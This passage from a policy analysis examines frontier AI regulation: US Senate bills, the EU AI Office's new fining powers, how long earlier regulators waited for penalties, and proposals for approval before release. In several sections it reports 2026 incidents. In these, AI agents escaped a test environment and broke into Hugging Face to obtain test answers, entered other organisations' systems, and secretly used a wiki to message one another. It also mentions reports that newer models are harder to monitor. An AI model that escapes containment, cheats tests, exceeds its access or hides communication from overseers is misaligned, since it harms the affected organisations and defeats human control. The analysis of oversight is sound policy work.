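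A general duty does not go out of date as detailed rules would, and this one, like opt-in spam laws, would make the company produce the evidence. Its weakness is that someone must decide what counts as "reasonable". Australia's commissioner has the same difficulty with the under-16 ban, and a commerce secretary would find it even harder to judge a safety programme that few outsiders understand. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the talks were already in trouble by then over how far the bill should go.

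Other senators have proposed narrower or harsher measures:

- Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a Secure AI Development Act that would bring in testing before release but leave the reporting of incidents voluntary, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. On reporting, that is weaker than what California already requires.
- A disclosure bill would have the FTC enforce its requirements, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. How much that is worth depends on whether Congress lets the FTC penalise a first offence.
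- Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed Senate leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported. A bill the two introduced in 2025 would have required developers to take part in a government testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without doing so.

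A daily penalty is the strongest of these designs because it makes delay expensive. Norway imposed a far smaller daily fine shortly before Meta changed its product.

Part of the case for acting soon is that AI agents broke into computer systems in the summer of 2026. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, argues in an interview with Grube (2026), *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens. In a letter on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for at least safety standards set by the government instead of companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They praised the companies' voluntary disclosures but observed that the companies decide how far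 these go.

Opponents of binding rules make two main arguments. The first, made in the June order, is that heavy regulation threatens the industry's growth and the American lead over other countries. The second is that fifty states could each impose different duties on a product that every customer uses in the same form. The similarity between the New York and California laws weakens that point for now. Congress also set a poor precedent with the CAN-SPAM Act, which replaced state spam laws with a weaker national rule.

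In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from another letter like the one in June, and a judge would have to hear the evidence. But a court hearing takes time, and the government might be unable to prove imminent risk until the harm had nearly arrived.

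The outside evaluators in Anthropic's draft would also need no licence. Facebook's experience is a warning, since the violations the FTC alleged continued through years of checks by outside assessors. Safety campaigners called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would override some state laws too, and Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

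No federal bill had become law by early December 2026. If Congress passes one that overrides state laws before it creates a federal penalty, the $1 million fines in California and New York could disappear. The export letter would then be the only power left to stop a model in the United States.

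## 2024 to 2026: the European AI Office gains the power to fine

The European Union wrote fines for AI developers into law at the outset but delayed them for two years. The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024, and the AI Act came into force that August. At first the Office could only advise companies and ask them for information, much as the early privacy offices did. But the Act set 2 August 2026 as the end of this stage, whereas the offices in Hesse and Ottawa never had such a date.

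The Office is less independent than a data protection authority because it is part of the Commission, which decides whether to fine a company. A fine on an American AI developer would come from politicians who also negotiate trade with Washington. In July 2026 the Commission announced fines of €890 million on Google under a separate competition law. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

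### Duties first, penalties a year later

The Act's main duties for AI developers concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Since 2 August 2025, a company that offers a new model of this kind in the EU has had to document how the model works, inform the firms that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

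Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay".

Because these duties are general, independent experts drafted a code of practice with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. As with the EU's disinformation code, signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

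In its guidelines, the Commission promises more trust to companies that sign the code and warns others to expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. In return, signatories accept more precise rules. For them, "without undue delay" means five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

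For the first year after the duties began, nobody could enforce them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the Office as very cooperative in this period. The Office could examine a model only if the provider agreed. According to KFGO, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in May 2026, but Anthropic had not agreed to give access to Mythos, a model whose hacking skills had alarmed Washington. The Office was already using its future powers as a threat. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that once the powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure" that it got access if it needed it, IAPP reported.

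The year of voluntary compliance achieved little, most clearly on copyright. Many developers published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and some did not answer the Office's informal questions.

### The powers, and how far they go

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to take these steps:

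1. It can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model.
2. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to it, including its source code. It may do this when the documents are not enough, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, warns of a systemic risk.
3. It can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
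4. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or through negligence. Misleading answers, refusing access and ignoring a requested change are also grounds for a fine.

A provider can avoid the later steps by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

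The €15 million figure is the higher one for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, far above California's cap, though the GDPR and the EU's law for online platforms set higher percentages. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for failures to supply information, but the official text, the European Commission's *Article 101*, sets one ceiling for all breaches.

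Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider withdraw a model from the market, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Neither power lets it remove the model itself. Accounts of its powers differ. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the Commission can cut off a company's access to the EU. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry in Ireland, told MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that fines are its strongest power.

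The withdrawal power is therefore only as strong as the fine behind it. A company that earns well over 3% of its turnover from selling a model in Europe might find it cheaper to refuse to withdraw it, at least until the Commission fines the company again. A daily penalty would solve this problem, but Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" only in passing and gives no rate. By contrast, the American export order took Anthropic's models offline within hours. Scannell adds that withdrawal might achieve little if people could still find the model on the internet.

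Fines should be easier to collect than in Ireland. Christoph points out that the Commission fines model providers directly, so no case has to pass through the national authority of the company's host country. As with X's fine, a company that appeals must pay or guarantee the money in the meantime.

### A small office with a short list of companies

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff five days before the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Two days later, Soares counted 38 people in the safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole Office. The Commission announced 38 more posts that week. McNeil's report describes the posts as a new team, but Soares explains that they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

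The Office's workload is growing as well. In July the EU adopted amendments to the Act that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and strengthened the Office, according to Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova. As proposed, the amendments would make the Office the only supervisor of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest platforms. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

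There is a real danger that understaffing will hold back the Office, as it did several European privacy authorities. But those authorities had to supervise whole economies, while only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its staff on those companies.

### The breaches of summer 2026

The Office's first serious cases arose before it could act on them. On 16 July Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a closed test environment during an internal evaluation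 and tried to get the answers to the test. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests (Foo, 2026).

A third case emerged in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months that spring and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, but Regnier would not say when the Commission received it.

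That date matters less than it seems, because it is unclear which deadline applied. Nobody stole anything from the wiki, and nobody showed that the agents had harmed anyone, so neither the five-day nor the fifteen-day limit clearly covers the case. The Next Web also points out that a reporting duty achieves little when the provider is slow to notice the incident.

Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Benifei urged the Office to use its powers more actively. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public.

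The two accounts may be compatible, since the officials gave no dates. Hugging Face published its disclosure first and named nobody, and OpenAI could have told the Commission within the next five days. Even by the officials' account, the Commission knew only what the companies chose to tell it, and the Office could not demand more until 2 August.

### From the first requests to December

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler gives that date, while Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv only that the requests had gone out that week. Some accounts suggest 26 August, but that is when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Euractiv and Borak, 2026) broke the news.

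The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored its informal questions. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and after that it can fine the company for not answering. The initial questions are therefore close to the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

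On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel about models that escape their developers' control. Five days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

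On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission had not opened them by 6 December, and a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the cases open before the new year, the Commission will have moved about as fast as it did against X, whose case began four months after the duties for the largest platforms took effect.

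### Does the Act cover a test that went wrong?

The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, according to the text reproduced by ETO. Whether the Act covers the breaches depends on how the courts read these two provisions.

The argument for the companies is simpler. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, Küsters notes that the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased. The duties to secure a model and report incidents apply to models on the market. OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible was a research model it never released. One of the Act's explanatory recitals strengthens this reading by extending the exemption to testing for products that a company means to sell.

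Those who think the Act does apply rely on several different arguments:

- **One of the models was a product.** The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach and is on sale in Europe. This is a strong point if Sol was already on the EU market when the breach happened. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly only in July, so the exact dates could decide it.
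- **The agents left the laboratory.** An agent inside another company's working systems is operating in real-world conditions. But the exception reads most naturally as covering a trial that somebody plans, and neither company planned for its models to get out.
- **Internal use may count as release.** The Commission told MLex that using a model inside the company might amount to placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. This makes sense for a model that employees rely on in their daily work. It is harder to apply to a model that the company was only testing.
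- **The failure was in the risk assessment.** People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This moves the breach from what the agents did to what the company should have foreseen, but it still has to get past the exemption.

Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, argued to MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets into the outside world. That is a good reason for legislators to close the gap, but a court has to start from the Act's text. Under it, the companies have the better case on the model OpenAI never released, and the Commission has a real chance on Sol.

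The Commission may have an easier option, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU. It can question them as providers of those models and fine them for a false or incomplete answer. They could object that the Commission has no right to ask about exempt research, but a misleading reply is much easier to prove than a negligent test. Australia's first fine on X and Britain's on 4chan were both for failing to answer questions.

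If the companies are right about the exemption, F in the deterrence condition is zero for anything that goes wrong before release, however large the maximum fine. Küsters calls this gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before a model reaches the market. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights. He suggests that in the short term the Commission could use the code or its guidance to say how companies must report incidents that happen before release.

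Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to state its interpretation now, since judging each case separately is "not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption covers the breaches, he thinks the Act needs updating, because the danger begins when the technology exists, before a company sells it.

### The four tests in December 2026

The Office passes the first test because the Commission's powers are in law and in force. The Commission adopted the procedural rules for evaluations and fines on 20 July 2026. The research exemption may still leave the most dangerous stage of development outside those powers.

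On the second test, the Office has made a start by using its weakest power within three weeks. Australia's privacy commissioner, by comparison, took six years to file a first penalty suit. But the Commission has not announced that it has evaluated a model, asked for changes or issued a fine. In November several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with the full range of powers. They also asked for staff who could check companies' claims, since the strictest duties rest largely on what providers say about themselves. Touzet thinks the first three to six months, which run to early February 2027 at the latest, will set the tone for years.

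There is no evidence yet on the third test, because nobody has had a fine to pay.

On the fourth, OpenAI changed its conduct. It halted development and testing of its most advanced models for two weeks and tightened its security and monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). But that report appeared on 19 August, five days before the Office sent its first request, so no formal step by the Office can have caused the pause. The prospect of fines may have contributed, but so may embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and the company's alarm at what had happened.

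The copyright requests should give a clearer result, because anyone can check how many companies now publish summaries of their training data. The companies had a legal duty to do so, and many ignored it for a year while nobody could punish them.

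## How long each change took, compared with the pace of AI development

The AI Office waited 31 months for the power to fine, a short time compared with earlier regulators. The table below covers eleven regimes that began with advice or voluntary promises and later gained the power to fine, and two that never did.

Each change is timed from when the office opened or the voluntary scheme began to when a regulator could first use the new power, sometimes a year or more after the vote that created it. Where the records give only a year, the count starts in July of that year. A fine counts as large if it was at least €50 million. This threshold is low, since Google earned that much in under four hours in 2018, but most of these regulators have never imposed a fine that large.

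| Regime | Start | Power to fine | Wait (years) | First fine | Months from power to first fine | First fine of €50m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, online hate speech | Dec 2015 | Oct 2017 | 1.8 | July 2019 | 21 | None |
| United States, frontier AI (California) | July 2023 | Jan 2026 | 2.5 | None yet | – | None |
| EU, AI models | Jan 2024 | Aug 2026 | 2.6 | None yet | – | None |
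| EU, online platforms | Sept 2018 | Aug 2023 | 4.9 | Dec 2025 | 28 | Dec 2025, X |
| Australia, online safety | July 2015 | Jan 2022 | 6.5 | Oct 2023 | 21 | None |
| Britain, spam | Dec 2003 | May 2011 | 7.4 | Nov 2012 | 18 | None |
| Britain, online safety | Apr 2017 | Mar 2025 | 7.9 | Oct 2025 | 7 | None |
| Australia, privacy | 1989 | Mar 2014 | 24.7 | Oct 2025 | 139 | None |
| Britain, privacy | 1984 | Apr 2010 | 25.8 | Nov 2010 | 7 | None |
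| Netherlands, privacy | 1989 | Jan 2016 | 26.5 | Nov 2018 | 34 | Aug 2024, Uber |
| France, privacy | Jan 1978 | Aug 2004 | 26.6 | June 2006 | 22 | Jan 2019, Google |
| New Zealand, privacy | 1993 | Never | 33 so far | – | – | – |
| Canada, privacy | July 1983 | Never | 43 so far | – | – | – |

Sweden's and Spain's privacy offices are not included because, from the start, Sweden's could refuse a licence and Spain's could issue fines. The Australian, Canadian and American spam laws also had penalties from the start.

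Some changes could be dated in more than one way. Australia's online safety commissioner could seek penalties from a few platforms as early as 2015, so the 6.5 years is the wait until it had that power over all platforms. The ICO's *Our history* dates its first privacy fines to October 2010, but the ICO served the notices on 24 November. Its power to fine spammers began on 26 May 2011, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Issues Revised Guidance on Fines*.

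The eleven completed waits are 1.8, 2.5, 2.6, 4.9, 6.5, 7.4, 7.9, 24.7, 25.8, 26.5 and 26.6 years, and the median is 7.4 years. Measuring each wait to the date legislators passed the law would lower the median to 6.5 years.

The overall median describes none of the regimes well, because none waited between 8 and 24 years. The four privacy offices that opened between 1978 and 1989 each waited about 25 years. The seven regimes that began in 2003 or later waited a median of 4.9 years.

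Regulators were much quicker to use the power to fine than legislatures were to grant it. Nine of the eleven have issued a fine, a median of 21 months after gaining the power. Australia's privacy commissioner took almost 12 years, and the other eight each took less than three.

Only three of these regulators have imposed a large fine. The fine came 41 years after the regulator opened in France, 35 years after it opened in the Netherlands, and about seven years after the disinformation code was introduced in the EU. The law was the main obstacle in France, where the maximum fine was €3 million until the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Eight months later, the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million. Under the same law, Ireland took three years and three months to impose a fine that large and the Netherlands took more than six years, so the legal maximum does not fully explain the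 delays.

If Canada and New Zealand count as waits longer than 8 years, there are 13 cases and the median rises to 7.9 years. The British and American AI institutes have also gone without powers, but for only three years, and New Zealand's social media code is four years old, so all three are too recent to count as failures.

### How the sample misleads

The median could easily change because there are only thirteen cases, with a gap in the middle. Adding one more office that waited as long as the French one would raise it to 16.3 years, and adding two would raise it to 24.7. Other offices did wait that long, such as Belgium's privacy authority, which could not fine companies until the GDPR took effect. The table therefore probably understates how long the typical European privacy office waited.

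Lawmakers also copied one another. The GDPR's drafters borrowed percentage fines from competition law, the Digital Services Act followed the GDPR, and New York rewrote its AI law to resemble California's. The agreement among the eleven laws is therefore weaker evidence than eleven independent decisions would be. A legislature with a model to follow can also move faster than Hesse or France could in the 1970s, so a median that includes the pioneers probably overstates the wait for a new regulator.

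Schemes that failed leave fewer records. An office that fines companies publishes its decisions, and lawyers write about them. The Online Privacy Alliance, which American companies founded in 1998, left no such records because it never punished its members. Leaving out schemes like this makes it seem that voluntary arrangements usually gain the power to punish, and sooner than they do.

Start dates create a similar bias. A scheme that began in 2018 can have a completed wait in the table only if it took eight years or less. Recent cases therefore look faster as a group than they are, because the slow ones from the same years haven't finished yet.

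A much larger collection of voluntary rules gives some idea of what the table leaves out. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, of Arizona State University, gathered 634 AI programmes published between 2001 and 2019 that set expectations no government could directly enforce, and summarised them in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Governments had created 36% of the programmes. Only about 30%, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, even counting internal committees and performance indicators. Marchant later put the share with no public mechanism at about two-thirds, in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*.

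The collection is a snapshot, so it can't show how many programmes later became law. About 90% of them dated from 2017 to 2019, and most had little time to do so before the count ended. It does show how unusual the regimes in the table are, since hundreds of voluntary programmes exist for every one that legislators turned into a law with fines. Marchant also points out that private gatekeepers can enforce a soft rule. Leading journals, for instance, publish stem cell research only from scientists who follow agreed standards. Frontier AI has no such gatekeeper, although large customers or insurers could become one.

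### How many models pass in the meantime

METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Over 11 weeks, its staff reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance explained about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

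The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers, and tasks with clear answers may not represent messier work. But the acceleration isn't unique to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* documents a clear speed-up in AI progress since 2024 on several measures, mainly of programming and mathematics.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling implies for the researchers themselves. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

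1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power grows at the old rate, the methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of the work. The work must therefore speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
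3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The model is very simple, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Even so, a regulator has no comparable gain. It can use AI to read documents faster, but companies still get the same time to reply, and courts still take as long to hear appeals.

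The comparison divides the number of months a regulatory step lasts by the number of months between models. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, so a full generation took about 13 months. Notable releases were more frequent, with only four months between Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, and Fable 5. For the typical large GDPR case, the table uses the average of the ten largest Irish inquiries, which took 457 months in total, or about 46 each.

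| Regulatory step | Months | Generations, at 13 months each | Notable releases, at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the power to fine | 89 | 6.8 | 22 |
| Typical large GDPR case, from inquiry to decision | 46 | 3.5 | 11 |
| The AI Office's wait for its powers | 31 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Median time from power to first fine | 21 | 1.6 | 5 |

If a regulator handled a case about an AI model at the GDPR's usual speed, the company would have released three or four newer generations by the time of the decision. Several more could follow during an appeal.

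These counts assume that the gaps of 2025 and 2026 continue, and they ignore how much each model improves. If METR's central estimate is right, 46 months now bring as much progress as 92 months (more than seven and a half years) did at the earlier rate. METR's range runs from 5 to 11.5 years. METR has also tracked the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that this length doubled about every seven months in METR's original estimate and every three and a half months for recent models. During the AI Office's 31 months without powers, task length would have grown about 20-fold at the slower rate and more than 400-fold at the faster one.

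The mismatch matters less for duties to assess risks, protect a model from theft or report an incident. These apply to each new model without any change in the law, much as the FTC's ban on deception came to cover websites. Orders about a particular model and technical thresholds, such as the AI Act's 10^25 operations, go out of date quickly.

Delay also weakens a fine less when the company is growing fast, because the AI Act bases its maximum fine on the previous year's turnover. If OpenAI's revenue doubled from its 2025 level while a case ran, the maximum would rise from about $390 million to $780 million. That increase would more than offset four years of discounting at 10% if the Commission fined near the maximum, which European privacy regulators have seldom done.

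### Where the comparison breaks down

Enforcement should be easier against frontier developers than against most of the companies in the earlier cases. There are perhaps 20 of them, and they have offices, bank accounts and paying customers in the countries that regulate them. A developer that has spent billions on data centres can't close its company and start another, as a nuisance caller can. It could still delay paying a fine for years by appealing, as companies do in Ireland.

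Governments also see a security interest in AI that they never saw in cookies or marketing emails. The United States took the most capable public model offline three days after its release, while the median regime in the table took more than seven years just to obtain a power. A government that is frightened enough can evidently avoid that delay. But the same interest can also protect a company, because a state that relies on a developer for its cyber defences may be reluctant to punish it and may keep what it knows secret.

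Other differences favour the developers. A privacy regulator can order a company to delete a database, but nobody can recall model weights after thieves have copied them, or undo a death. Every fine comes after the event, so it protects people only if the threat of it changed the company's decision beforehand. The maximum fine also doesn't rise with the size of the harm. If a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue caused $100 billion of damage, the AI Act would allow a fine of about 0.4% of the damage. The company could lose more in lawsuits, up to everything it owns, but even that threat would be too small if the possible harm were larger.

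The regulators also depend on developers for much of what they know. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is the deepest outside look at how fast a developer is moving, but Anthropic invited it and kept the right to remove non-public information. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. That is a respectable reason, but it means the public cannot check the conclusion. A regulator with the power to demand documents would be better able to check it, if it had people who could interpret them.

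Those people are scarce, and developers can pay them far more. CAISI's budget is $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way. In 2025, OpenAI took in that much about every ten hours.

Finally, states compete for the industry. Ireland's reputation for caution came from hosting a few large companies. With AI, the stakes include military power, and the main rival is China. Limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This argument gives every government a reason to wait for others to regulate first. It is weaker for rules that cost little, such as incident reporting, than for rules that delay or block a product.

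### Approval before release

If penalties arrive too late for some harms, a regulator could instead check a model before the public can use it, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. The policy researcher Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for this in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes. They called licensing a more preventative approach, already common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an approval system like the FDA's, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

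Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulation modeled mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Independent testers would examine any AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers, which are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei thinks policy is at least a year behind the technology. He also complains that a new drug takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. At the rate above, that is more than six generations of AI models.

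Opponents focus on that delay. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while developers build models in months. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's departing AI adviser, promised in July 2026 that there would "not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He said that needing "a team of lawyers" to release a model would slow the process.

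The delay is a danger, but the comparison with drugs exaggerates it. Drug trials are slow largely because researchers must wait to see how the drugs affect people. Testers can run a model thousands of times a day, so the length of a review depends mostly on staff, computing power and how much proof the law requires. The June 2026 executive order gives the government up to 30 days, about a thirteenth of a model generation or a quarter of the gap between notable releases. Such a review would find only the dangers that testers know how to look for. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, accepts that clearing a model is an assessment and "not a scientific fact".

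Sweden's licensing system for computer files, which became overloaded, is a more relevant warning than the FDA. But a frontier regulator would review only a few dozen models a year if the threshold stayed high enough to exempt everyone else.

Castro's other objections are stronger. He argues that models are information products, closer to software or speech than to pills, and that the United States has long rejected government approval before publication. American courts might well agree, at least about some models. He also expects foreign developers to keep releasing models that anyone can download, so a determined criminal could use one of those even if approval rules stopped American companies from selling dangerous models. This is a strong argument against relying on national approval alone, but it is weaker when the most dangerous models come from the country that approves them, as they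 did in 2026.

The most persuasive objection is political, because a regulator who can delay a release can also punish a company that the government dislikes. The Cato Institute expects an approval agency to bring favouritism, capture by the industry and legal uncertainty. Yet it judges the informal American system of 2026 to be worse in some respects, because an agency under a statute would have to give technical reasons, hear appeals and answer to Congress. The United States government has already blocked one release and delayed another, so the choice is no longer between approval and no approval. A statute could limit that power as well as grant it.

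Supporters disagree about who should do the checking. Sexton sets out two options:

- **CAISI could decide.** It already tests models and can use classified information, but its decisions would be open to pressure from the White House. Sexton wants a budget of at least $100 million a year.
- **Private auditors could check companies under a government licence.** This might keep politicians at a distance and work faster. But the developers would pay the auditors, who might become rubber stamps.

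Under the FRONTIER Act, a private auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide beforehand whether the model should be released.

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for approving frontier models, lists several steps, some of them urgent, that governments should take before they require approval. A government that starts licensing models before it can test them properly will either approve or delay them all.

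Approval at the point of release also has a gap, which became clear in the summer of 2026. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released, so an FDA for AI that looked only at finished products would not have examined it. Drug regulators deal with the same problem by requiring permission for human trials, well before a medicine goes on sale. The equivalent for AI would be requiring permission to run a dangerous test or to use a powerful model inside the company. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem, since the secretary's emergency orders could apply to a model still in development, but somebody would have to notice the danger in time.
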